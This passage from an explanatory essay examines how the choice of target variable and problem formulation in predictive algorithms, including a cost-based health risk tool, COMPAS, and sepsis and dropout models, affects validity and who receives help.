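the average of many measurements approaches Y* as long as the errors average zero. But errors can lean one way, and lean further for some people than for others. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which men and women both overstated their height, men more often and by more. Averaging such reports does not remove the exaggeration. Costs in the invented example are perfectly reliable, since they fall short by the same 25% for everyone in group B, however often the plan adds them up.

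### Seven aspects of validity

Jacobs and Wallach divide validity into seven aspects, and they divide one of these, content validity, into three parts. The table below adapts their questions to a target variable, and its last column applies them to the invented plan's use of cost as a measure of need.

| Aspect | Question | Cost as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the values look plausible? | Yes, within each group sicker people cost more |
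| Content: contestedness | Do people disagree about what the intended outcome means, and have the developers said which meaning they chose? | The example settles this by defining need as a number of illnesses; real need is open to dispute |
| Content: substantive | Does the target reflect everything that belongs to the intended outcome, and nothing else? | No, cost also reflects how much care people get |
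| Content: structural | Does the target relate to its ingredients in the right way? | No, a dollar stands for more illness in B than in A |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other, already validated measures of the same thing? | Its correlation with the number of illnesses is 0.95 |
| Discriminant | Does it follow something it should not? | Yes, average cost is $3,000 in A and $2,250 in B, although both groups are equally sick |
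| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that played no part in building it? | Less well than it should: at equal cost, people in B would probably spend more days in hospital |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what there is good reason to believe about the intended outcome? | No, it suggests that people with poor access to care are healthier |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on it, and is that acceptable? | 100 of the 200 sickest people get no support |

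The aspects of validity carry different weight. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, compare face validity to a statistical test that can reject a hypothesis but never confirm it. Implausible values are enough to rule out a target, but plausible ones establish very little. Convergent validity is awkward to assess because people distrust a new measure that disagrees with an established one, yet have no use for one that agrees with it exactly. Assessing discriminant validity requires knowing in advance how strong a correlation should be. For example, a measure of socioeconomic status in the United States would be suspect if it had no correlation with race or a perfect correlation with gender.

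Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree that people have to argue for, and they offer no total score or pass mark.

### Would a validity check have approved cost?

The invented plan resembles a real algorithm that used future costs to decide which patients needed extra care. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, claim that a conventional check of validity would have passed the algorithm, because cost is a dependable measure, or "operationalization", of use. They propose a wider standard, *representational veracity*, which requires that data still truthfully represent people and their conditions when the data are used.

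A careless check could have approved cost as the target. In the invented plan, the correlation between cost and illness is 0.95 across all 1,000 people and 1 within each group. Cost picks out the people with five illnesses with an AUC of 0.94, far above the cutoff of 0.7 that one interviewee used. The fault appears only when one compares people from A and B who cost the same. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that an initial evaluation of the real algorithm, based on cost, suggested it was well calibrated across racial groups. But that evaluation tested predictions of cost, on the assumption that cost was the right thing to predict.

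Jacobs and Wallach applied validity theory to the real algorithm years before the 2026 claim, and found problems with its substantive, discriminant, predictive and consequential validity. The claim also depends on the word "use". Cost may well be a good measure of how much care people use, but the algorithm's developers wanted to find people who needed care. An evaluator who asks whether cost measures use has already replaced the intended outcome. The claim is a fair warning about hasty practice, but it is wrong about the result of the kind of validity check Jacobs and Wallach describe.

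Adebamowo and colleagues also say that construct validity (the social scientists' term for validity in this sense) leaves out whether the intended outcome is ethically appropriate. Jacobs and Wallach address much of this through contestedness and consequential validity. The newer standard does add questions about whether the original consent covers a new use of the data, whether anyone can trace the data's history, and whether the people described can contest the use. These are worth asking, but none is needed to see that cost is a poor measure of need. The useful question for that, on the paper's list for reviewers, is whether the proxy tracks the intended outcome in every population where the model will run, and it would also be part of a careful validity check.

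### Where the gap comes from

The 2023 framework of Guerdan and colleagues explains why a target may be off by tracing the gap between Y and Y* to five sources of what they call *target variable bias*. Their causal diagram links the features, the facts known only to the human decision-maker, the decision, the intended outcome and the recorded one. Which sources can arise depends partly on whether the decision affects the outcome. Estimating a meal's calories doesn't change them, so a model that estimates them faces only one of the five sources, measurement error. Jailing a defendant changes what the defendant can do next, so all five can arise.

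Suppose a court wants to know whether a defendant would commit a crime if released. Its files record arrests, which miss some crimes and include some innocent people (*outcome measurement error*). Some of the people it released had supervision that kept them out of trouble, so their records understate the risk they would have posed without it (*intervention effects*). The people it jailed have no record of what they would have done outside (*selective labels*). Judges jailed some kinds of defendants more often than others, so the usable records contain too few defendants of those kinds (*selection bias*). Judges may also have acted on things that aren't in the files, such as a defendant's manner in court, and these may be related to later crime (*confounding*). If so, the standard statistical corrections for the effects of past decisions can't fully work.

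The distinctions matter because each source needs a different remedy. Even if the court replaced arrests with a flawless record of crimes, it would not know what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The coeliac team had an accurate medical test, but only patients whom doctors had chosen to test had a result, which led to selective labels and selection bias. Developers often leave their assumptions about the target unstated. Of the published methods for combining human and machine decisions that Guerdan and colleagues tabulate, five treat Y and Y* as equal.

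### Outcomes that never happened

Even complete and accurate records may lack the quantity that decision-makers want, because that quantity concerns something that didn't happen. Tal (2023) gives an example in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*. In the mid-1990s, Rich Caruana trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could decide whom to admit to hospital. The network did well, with an AUC of 0.86. But another program, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

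The rule was true in those hospitals because doctors often sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment brought their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to admit would have given asthmatics low priority and denied them the care that had lowered their death rate.

The death records were accurate, and death was the outcome the doctors cared about, but they wanted to know how likely each patient would be to die if everyone got the same care. Suppose that 20% of asthmatics would die with ordinary care and 5% die with intensive care. A model trained on the recorded deaths would learn to predict 5%, but the doctors need the 20% figure to decide whom to admit. A model that predicted 20% would be more useful but would score worse on the test data. Tal calls this mismatch *target specification bias*.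 It differs from the problem with cost, where the label measures a substitute for what was meant and a better label might help. Here no label could supply the 20%, because the hospital would have to withhold intensive care from asthmatics to observe it.

More data from the same hospital would show the same pattern. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Tal adds that the bias tends to grow as data quality improves, because the effect in the data is real. The pneumonia team discovered the bias because one of its programs produced rules that people could read, and because doctors could explain the odd rule.

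Tal proposes metrology, the science of measurement, as a model for better practice. The official definition of the second refers to a caesium atom free from all outside disturbance, a condition no laboratory achieves. Physicists vary the density of the atoms in an atomic clock, work out what the frequency would be at zero density, and include the uncertainty of that calculation in the clock's stated accuracy. Tal wants developers to report accuracy similarly, relative to the hypothetical outcome that decision-makers want to predict, with a margin for what nobody knows.

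The comparison with clocks makes the task look easier than it is. Physicists have a well-tested theory of their clocks and can change the density at will, while a hospital knows less precisely what intensive care does and can't experiment as freely. Tal accepts that methods for this kind of reporting are at an early stage in machine learning, and that somebody still has to choose the hypothetical. For example, "the same care" could mean a bed on an ordinary ward or treatment at home, and the risk would differ between the two.

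### When nobody has recorded the intended outcome

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* distinguishes outcomes that nobody can observe, such as all the crimes people commit, from those that nobody has collected, such as detailed assessments of patients' needs. Developers can sometimes fix the second problem by paying to collect the data, although this can also mean more surveillance. Otherwise they have to rely on indirect evidence.

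Developers can compare the target with other recorded outcomes. Guerdan and colleagues describe *outcome cross-validation*, in which developers train a model on one proxy and test it on several others that experts also consider reasonable. Coston and colleagues cite a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home. Removal depends partly on the authorities' own behaviour. Researchers found that children with high scores were also more likely to be hospitalised with an injury. Hospitals record injuries separately from the agency's decisions, so this is better evidence than agreement with another of the agency's own records. But injury records provide little evidence about neglect that leaves no injury.

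Agreement between proxies does not prove that either is right, because they may share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach warn that a risk score based on arrests would probably agree with other scores based on arrests, which gives a false sense of security. In the invented plan, counts of prescriptions and clinic visits would probably agree with cost, because group B gets less of everything. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) suggests a more demanding comparison, between several acceptable proxies and an "impermissible" one, such as race or an outcome the model isn't meant to predict. A model can do well on an acceptable proxy while strongly predicting the impermissible one. The comparison can expose a bad model, but a model that passes may still have a flaw that nobody thought to test for.

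One can also measure the intended outcome more carefully for a small sample, as the maths-tutoring team did where it had reading scores. If the health plan paid nurses to count illnesses in 50 people from each group, it would find that $750 in B corresponded to as much illness as $1,000 in A, and it could adjust the target. But if the nurses visited only people already in the programme, they would meet nobody from B and find that cost matched illness perfectly. *proxymate* (2026), a framework for checking proxies, makes the general points that a strongly correlated proxy can still give biased estimates and that checks on individual cases can look fine when the sample doesn't represent the population.

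Developers also need to argue that the better measure is valid. If the nurses counted illnesses from medical charts, they would miss any that no doctor had diagnosed, and group B would probably have more of those. Developers can avoid this problem by inventing data in which they know Y*, as in the two-group example. Such data show what would happen if certain assumptions were true, but not whether they are true anywhere.

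When no better measure is available, developers can still use *sensitivity analysis* to calculate how wrong the target would have to be to change a conclusion. Suppose the health plan has only cost data. The costliest people in B cost $3,750 each, and the last 100 people to get places cost $4,000 each. If spending on B were 6.25% below need, the costliest people in B would be as needy as those 100, since 3,750 / (1 − 0.0625) = 4,000. With any larger shortfall, half the list would be wrong. The plan now knows that a small error would change its list, but it can't learn from this calculation that the real shortfall is 25%.

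Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, did this for tools that predict whether a defendant will offend again. The data record rearrests, and police may be less likely to catch white offenders than Black ones. Fogliato and colleagues let α stand for the share of white defendants who reoffended without being arrested. For simplicity, they assumed that every Black defendant who reoffended was rearrested and that there were no false arrests. They then examined how the results would change as α grew.

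COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use, appeared well calibrated by race as a predictor of rearrest. But if 4 in every 100 white defendants had reoffended without being rearrested, it could fail the same test as a predictor of reoffending, depending on those defendants' scores. At about 7 in 100, it might fail whatever their scores. Under a different statistical test, 20 such defendants were enough to make it fail if all of them had scored 8 out of 10.

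Undetected offences can also make a tool look worse than it is. Fogliato and colleagues used Pennsylvania sentencing data to build a tool that overestimated white offenders' risk of rearrest. The data included 13,552 white offenders with a recorded new offence. If another 1,001 had reoffended undetected, they could have accounted for the whole discrepancy. They would have made up 6.9% of all white reoffenders, detected or not.

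Because these results rest on few assumptions about who escapes arrest, they allow a wide range of possible answers. COMPAS had an AUC of about 0.69 for white defendants when judged by rearrest. If α is 0.12, which would make white defendants' rate of reoffending equal to the rate recorded for Black defendants, the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than guessing, to 0.84. Stronger assumptions would narrow the range, but one can't test them with the arrest data. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) broadens the method by basing its sensitivity analysis on causal models, and notes that this approach can include models like those in the 2023 framework.

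Evidence about α has to come from outside the arrest records. For drug crimes, Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white people were at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, although Black people were more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so. For violent crimes, the limited evidence suggests that differences in policing are not a major factor in arrests. Rearrest may therefore measure reoffending tolerably well for violent crimes but poorly for drug crimes, even within the same dataset.

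## How much does the choice of target change who is helped?

When a target fits some people better than others, the people it fits badly may miss out on a job interview or a place in a care programme. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) examined how this happens in hiring. Passi and Barocas draw three causes of unequal results from it: the quality the target records may be spread unevenly across groups, and for some groups the records may be less accurate or the target may be harder to predict.

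An employer might define a good employee as one who is rarely late, but punctuality can be unevenly distributed across groups. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) points out that poorer people may live further from work, so traffic and late trains delay them more often. If immigrants are poorer on average, this target puts them at a disadvantage even when the time sheets are accurate and they outperform their colleagues in other ways. Passi and Barocas add that such a choice can be defensible, but it can also be a deliberate cover for discrimination. It may also be avoidable, because another target would serve the business just as well with less disparity.

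Supervisors often rate workers unevenly. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), given to the American agency that enforces employment discrimination law, describes an employer that has rated disabled workers below equally good colleagues. A model trained on those ratings learns to do the same. The flaw in the ratings is *label bias*, a gap between the target and the intended outcome that differs systematically between groups.

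Even an accurate target may be hard to predict for some groups from the available features. For example, employers put great weight on the reputation of an applicant's university, although it may be a poor indicator of job skills. Members of some disadvantaged groups graduate from prestigious universities less often, so a model that relies on this feature will miss many of their able members.

Each cause needs a different remedy. Better records would correct the biased ratings, and more detailed applications might reveal able people from little-known universities. Neither would help the late commuters, because their lateness is already recorded accurately. Their employer would have to pick another target or decide that punctuality is worth the disparity.

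### Predicting costs to find the sick

The invented health plan with groups A and B is a simplified version of the best-known case of label bias. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial product that American health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex illnesses help such as dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. They are expensive, so places are limited. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year.

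The algorithm uses one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical costs the following year. Its features include age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For those above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their primary-care doctors to consider enrolment.

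Outside researchers rarely see the workings of a commercial algorithm. Obermeyer and colleagues had its scores, features and target, along with medical records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all of them insured. They could therefore take patients with the same score R and compare their actual illness H in the year that the score was about. By their test, the algorithm is unbiased if

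E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White],

which means that Black and White patients with the same score are equally sick on average.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Based on earlier research, the difference in blood sugar alone implies a 30% difference in death rates.

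Their costs, however, were similar. In the top 5% of scores, care cost $35,541 on average for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The algorithm was well calibrated by race as a predictor of cost.

The bias arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. On average, Black patients in the sample cost 12% more than White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, but they had 58% more chronic conditions. Less of their cost came from surgery and specialists, and more came from emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get to a doctor even with insurance, and that Black patients have less trust in the health system. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to White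 doctors.

Cost was an understandable choice of target. One aim of the programmes is to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. But the programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on routine care. This suggests two other targets: avoidable costs, which come from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the number of chronic conditions that flare up during the year.

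Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two thirds of their data, changing only the target, and tested them on the remaining third. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest predictions from each model.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
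| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own target and reasonably well on the others, but the share of Black patients is nearly twice as high when the target is chronic conditions as when it is total costs. Switching from total costs to chronic conditions would move a net 126 of every 1,000 places from White patients to Black patients. For a plan concerned only with spending, the switch would have a drawback, because the patients selected would account for about a quarter less of the total cost.

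### Why the correction reaches 46.5%

The study's abstract gives a much larger figure. It reports that removing the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Both percentages are the Black share of all patients above the 97th percentile, though the wording could easily be read as the share of Black patients who get help.

Obermeyer and colleagues got the 46.5% by simulating exchanges of patients, not from a model. They compared a White patient above the line with a Black patient below it and, if the Black patient was sicker, gave the Black patient the White patient's place. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. In the invented plan, this procedure would replace the 100 members of A who have four illnesses with the 100 members of B who have five. A model that predicted illness perfectly would choose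 the same people.

The simulation uses the conditions that patients turned out to have that year, while a model has to forecast them from the previous year's claims. The exchange also runs in only one direction, so it never gives a place to a sick White patient below the line. And it starts from the commercial algorithm's 17.7%, whereas the researchers' own cost model selected a group that was 14.1% Black. The change from 14.1% to 26.7% is therefore a better guide to what a new label can achieve than the 46.5%, which shows how large the disparity in health was.

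Doctors could have corrected for the scores, because they made many of the enrolment decisions. Only 1.3% of patients enrolled, and 19.2% of those were Black. If the hospital had filled the same places at random among patients with similar scores, the Black share would have been 18.3%, which is not significantly different. Choosing the patients with the most predicted conditions at each score level would have raised it to 26.9%. These simulations leave out many administrative and personal factors that affect enrolment, so they are weak evidence about the doctors' judgement, but they do suggest that the doctors' decisions did little to offset the choice of label.

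### What became of the algorithm

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients nationwide. By its calculation, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build the improvement into a later version.

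According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, the study did not name the algorithm or its developer, and eight of the top American health insurers declined to comment. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) told a Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use, and that many developers sold predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". He did not say whether the product from the 2019 study was still in use, or whether its manufacturer had released the new version.

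### When an extra feature makes decisions worse

A team with only costs or arrests to learn from can still choose its features. Under label bias, adding a feature can improve predictions of the target but worsen predictions of the intended outcome, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. The usual advice to include every available feature, because training will give a useless one little weight, can therefore fail.

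Suppose that police detect half of all offences in a heavily patrolled district and a fifth elsewhere. Ana lives in the patrolled district and Ben doesn't, and each was arrested twice this year. Ana has probably committed about four offences and Ben about ten. Suppose also that people in both places commit four offences a year on average, and that each person's count moves halfway back to that average the next year. Ana then commits four more offences and Ben seven, so Ana can expect 2 arrests and Ben 1.4. A model that includes the district will rate Ana as the higher risk, which is right for arrests but wrong for offences. A model that uses only past arrests will rate them equally, which is also wrong for offences, but by less.

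The general result compares two models that predict Y as well as their features allow. One uses the features X, and the other also uses an extra feature Z. Adding Z changes the mean squared error on the intended outcome Y* by

E[Var(f(X,Z) | X)] − 2 E[Cov(f(X,Z), Y* | X)].

The variance measures how much Z spreads out the predictions for people who are alike on X. It is never negative, so it can only add to the error. The covariance is positive if those changes in the predictions tend to move in the same direction as Y*. When the target is exactly the intended outcome, the covariance equals the variance, and adding information never makes the predictions worse. Under label bias, the covariance can be zero or negative, and then the extra feature makes the predictions worse.

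If a single feature Z enters the model linearly, developers should leave it out when, among people alike on X, it is correlated with Y and Y* in opposite directions, or with Y but not with Y*. A feature can also do harm by moving predictions in the right direction but so far that the error still grows.

Developers can calculate the correlation with Y from their data, but the correlation with Y* usually depends on an assumption. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show this with 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. One model predicted rearrest from age and past arrests, and another also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Nobody knew who had really reoffended, so the researchers simulated it under different assumptions, which the arrest data could not confirm or rule out. The simpler model predicted offending better when they assumed that people from heavily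 policed areas offended less than others of the same age and record, but the fuller model did better when they assumed that such people offended sufficiently more.

One study compared two models on a synthetic copy of hospital data, released by Obermeyer's team, and used recorded illness to judge which patients each model selected. Both models predicted cost. The larger one used 150 features, including past costs, race, sex and age, and the smaller one used only the 128 that described current health. For any number of places, selecting patients with the smaller model enrolled more Black patients and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions. A health plan with good records of illness could train a model on them directly. The result is more useful to a plan that can measure illness only in a sample too small to train a model but large enough to check which features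 to drop.

### Choosing a label from a small sample

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes AEquity, a test for choosing among candidate labels with little data. The test uses an autoencoder, a neural network that is trained to compress each record and reconstruct it. For each label, developers take the patients it marks as high-risk and train the network on samples of different sizes, separately for each group. They estimate, on a logarithmic scale, how many examples the network needs to learn what the group's members are like, based on how the reconstruction error falls as the sample grows. A large difference between groups suggests that the label picks out different sorts of patients in each, so developers choose the label with the smallest difference.

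The researchers tried the test on 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data Obermeyer's team had released. With total costs as the label, the high-risk Black and White patients differed by 0.47, so one group needed about 1.4 times as many examples as the other. With chronic conditions, the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The test therefore favoured the same label as the full study, though the researchers knew the right answer in advance.

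AEquity compares patients with each other without considering their need for care. A label such as "had a hip replacement" might select very similar Black and White patients and still miss most people who need help. A good label could also fail AEquity's test if an illness takes different forms in the two groups. Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs clearly identified gold-standard labels and cannot pinpoint the cause of a bias.

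Their work on a national health survey shows how using the test to choose a target can change the question a model answers. The test favoured death within five years over death within one year because Black and White patients looked more alike over the longer period. But a programme for people in immediate danger needs predictions of death within one year.

### Several defensible targets

Sometimes no label is clearly best. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, measure how much it matters which one an organisation chooses. They train a separate model for each reasonable target and combine the predictions into a single score,

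s(x) = α₁f₁(x) + α₂f₂(x) + … + α_K f_K(x),

where the weights α are zero or more and add up to 1. The organisation gives its limited places to the people with the highest scores. Some people get a place under certain weights and lose it under others. *Stable* people get the same decision whatever the weights.

Combining targets can select someone whom no single target would. Suppose three people compete for one place, and their predicted values for two targets, on a common scale, are 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 6 and 6. Ranking by either target alone selects one of the people with a 10. Averaging the two gives scores of 5, 5 and 6, so the third person is selected. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found the same effect in partly artificial data, where one target favoured young patients, another favoured old ones, and a combination selected more people from a middle-aged group than either target alone.

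They also applied the method to total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions in the released hospital data. The models selected patients who accounted for similar shares of most outcomes, but the proportion of Black patients among those selected varied by more than 10 percentage points. The combination with the highest proportion of Black patients weighted chronic conditions at 0.95 and total costs at 0.05, so it was close to using chronic conditions alone.

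Earlier research had shown that models with nearly the same error on one target can select different people. In the hospital data, changing the target altered far more decisions than switching between such models. The choice of what to predict therefore affects who gets help more than fine-tuning the model does. Still, a sizeable group of patients were selected under every combination of target and model. Watson-Daniels and colleagues argue that the decision is not arbitrary for these people, and that an organisation with few of them may need to think harder about its choice of model.

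All of this depends on which targets count as reasonable. Total cost was one of the three, although the 2019 study gives a strong reason to exclude it as a measure of need. Removing a target can raise the number of stable people but cannot lower it, so an organisation has to judge whether each target is valid before it can tell how arbitrary its decisions are.

### Arrest as a proxy for crime

The hospital already had a better label than cost in its own files, but courts have no comparable record of crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe estimating the true risk of offending as difficult and perhaps impossible. One defence of using arrest data is therefore that judges have to assess risk somehow and have no better record.

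The defence is largely right about the records, but arrests aren't necessarily a good proxy just because they are the best available. A court could also choose to predict something narrower than crime in general. Obermeyer told the Senate that developers who predict costs should not be able to claim that they predict health needs. By the same standard, a tool trained on arrests should be sold as a predictor of rearrest.

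The difference matters in the dispute over COMPAS. In 2016, ProPublica reported that the tool was more likely to rate Black defendants high-risk when they were not rearrested, and to miss White defendants who were. Critics of the report replied that COMPAS was calibrated by race. Later work proved that a calibrated tool cannot also have equal error rates when the groups' rearrest rates differ. A popular reading of this result is that the gaps in error rates only reflect the different rearrest rates and would shrink if those rates were equal.

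Fogliato and colleagues tested that reading with their sensitivity analysis, in which some White defendants reoffend without being caught. COMPAS had rated 23% of White defendants who were not rearrested as high-risk, and 48% of those who were rearrested as low-risk. The effect of the uncaught reoffenders depends on how COMPAS had rated them:

| Share of uncaught White reoffenders rated high-risk | Gap in false alarms | Gap in missed reoffenders |
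|---|---|---|
| Below 23% | can narrow | widens |
| Between 23% and 52% | widens | widens |
| Above 52% | widens | can narrow |

The disparities would remain even if the two races offended at equal rates. When Fogliato and colleagues assumed enough uncaught reoffenders to make the rates equal, no way of distributing them narrowed both gaps, and most made the disparities larger than they appeared in the arrest data.

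Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that their simplifying assumptions are implausible, including the assumption that reoffending by Black people is recorded without error. *The Fragility of Fairness* reproduced their bounds but warned that sensitivity analysis can give a false sense of security when its assumptions are unrealistic.

A court could limit the target to violent crime, where the evidence suggests arrests are less distorted by race. But most arrests are for lesser offences, so the model would have far fewer cases to learn from and its predictions might be less accurate. Leaving out neighbourhood as an input might also help, if the court has good reason to think it reflects policing more than crime.

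For some offences, researchers have found better evidence than arrests. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study that estimated speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that police issued tickets at different rates across neighbourhoods, even after accounting for how much people sped. Another study, in Seattle, combined surveys of who was delivering drugs with direct observation and found a racial gap in arrests. Such evidence is too limited to train a court's risk tool, but it can show how far arrest records mislead for a particular offence.

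## How does a formulation decide who is counted?

A system can help only the people it makes predictions about, even if its target is perfect. Developers choose those people when they define the prediction population, and they change the group again when they choose the unit, the time horizon, the categories and the point at which the system ends. Researchers have paid little attention to these choices. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) sorted about 300 papers on fairness by the stage of development they addressed. Most of the effort had gone into statistical modelling, and problem formulation was among the neglected stages.

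### Seventh graders or eleventh graders

Black and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which pupils will not graduate from high school, and ask whether it should cover 7th, 9th or 11th graders. Each version would serve different pupils. Suppose that 200 of the pupils who start 7th grade together never graduate, and that 30 of them leave before 9th grade, 100 during 9th or 10th grade, and 70 later. A model for 9th graders can reach at most 170 of the 200, and a model for 11th graders at most 70.

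The 11th-grade model would probably have the best test score, because by then a pupil's file holds years of marks and absences. Suppose it finds 80% of the future dropouts in its population and the 7th-grade model finds 40%. The 11th-grade model still finds fewer pupils, 56 compared with 80, because 130 of the dropouts leave before 11th grade. A test on 11th graders can't show this difference, because those 130 pupils are not in the test data.

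Starting early has drawbacks too. The 7th-grade model would probably flag more pupils who were going to graduate anyway. Its training data would also be older, since pupils who started 7th grade less than six years ago haven't had time to graduate. The choice depends partly on what the school can offer, because a course that helps a 17-year-old make up missing credits can't help someone who left at 15.

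Developers can also change the population by choosing which records to use. Black and colleagues cite research on environmental enforcement in which the types of permit report included could create or reduce disparities, because some kinds of regulated facility cluster in areas with larger minority populations. A model may also be used on people unlike those in its training data. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) warns that models trained at well-resourced institutions may do systematically worse at poorer ones with different patients, and says developers need a way to check this before anyone uses the model there.

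### Units and categories

The choice of unit can leave out people who are nominally in the population. Suppose a district can afford tutors for one school. School A has 1,000 pupils, of whom 100 will drop out, and School B has 200, of whom 40 will. If a model ranks schools by dropout rate, the tutors go to B, and the 100 pupils who will drop out of A get no help. A model that ranks pupils could select some from both schools, though sending tutors to two places might cost more. Using households as the unit can also leave people out. A couple with a joint income of $80,000 looks comfortable in the data even if one partner controls the money and the other can't afford a dentist.

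Categories determine which differences a team can see. If a child welfare tool records race only as White, Black or Other, the team can miss differences among the people in "Other". The tool could work badly for Native American families and well for Asian families, and the average for the category could still look fine. Black and colleagues asked 37 graduate students, all with some training in machine learning, to trace harms to their causes. One group discussed a tool with these categories and suggested that the coarse categories explained the harm to Black communities, but Black and colleagues see no plausible way for that to happen.

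Developers also create categories when they divide a number into classes. According to Black and colleagues, research on tax audits found that who gets selected changes greatly when a model predicts whether misreported tax exceeds some amount instead of predicting the amount. For example, one taxpayer might have a 90% chance of owing an extra $2,000 and another a 10% chance of owing $100,000. A model that predicts who owes more than $1,000 ranks the first taxpayer higher, while a model that predicts the amount owed ranks the second higher, because the second's expected amount is $10,000 and the first's is $1,800.

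Medical outcomes need similar dividing lines. Doctors grade recovery after a cardiac arrest on a five-point scale from normal functioning to brain death. Many studies count the third grade as a poor outcome, but *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts it as a good one because these patients often keep improving after they leave hospital.

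### Four ways to predict sepsis

How a formulation handles time affects both whom a model covers and how well it appears to perform. Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021), in *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*, used records of 19,976 hospital admissions in Denmark to set up sepsis prediction in four ways. Each version used the previous 12 hours of data to predict sepsis up to 12 hours ahead, and the researchers trained the same five algorithms on each.

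| Framing | When the model makes a prediction | Cases with sepsis : without | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time to onset | 12 hours before sepsis starts, or at a random time for patients who never get it | 1 : 15 | 0.906 |
| Sliding window | Every six hours | 1 : 750 | 0.756 |
| Sliding window with dynamic inclusion | Every six hours, once the patient shows some sign of organ dysfunction | 1 : 483 | 0.747 |
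| On clinical demand | Whenever staff assess the patient for an early warning score | 1 : 244 | 0.779 |

The first framing looks far better than the others, but no hospital could use it. To run the model 12 hours before sepsis starts, staff would have to know when it was going to start. The model also learned to treat high blood oxygen as a sign of sepsis. Lauritsen and colleagues call this association wrong and suspect that the framing caused it.

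The framing also changed which algorithm looked best. The 0.906 came from the extra trees method, which scored 0.566 with sliding windows. The XGBoost method scored almost the same with a fixed time to onset (0.777) as on clinical demand (0.779). A team that used the first framing to choose its algorithm would therefore have chosen one that did badly in a framing it could use.

The AUC also doesn't show the burden of false alarms. Suppose a model catches 80% of the cases with sepsis and raises a false alarm in 10% of the others. With one sepsis case for every 15 others, staff get about two false alarms for each correct one. At 1 to 244 they get about 30, and at 1 to 750 about 94. The ratios differ mainly because the first framing counts each admission once, while a sliding window turns one admission into many cases, nearly all of them without sepsis.

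Lauritsen and colleagues recommend making predictions when somebody will use them, which reduces false alarms. In the on-demand version, staff were already at the bedside and every case had a heart rate on record, whereas more than a third of cases lacked one in the first two versions. But that version also makes predictions depend on staff attention, so a patient whom nurses rarely assess gets few of them. The argument that it is useful is based on how wards work, since the researchers used only past records and didn't try any of the models in patient care.

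The study also left out admissions shorter than 24 hours or longer than 50 days, so all four versions excluded anyone who arrived with fast-moving sepsis and died within a day. Lauritsen and colleagues point out that a working system couldn't apply this rule, because nobody knows at admission how long a patient will stay.

### Outcomes only for the people somebody chose

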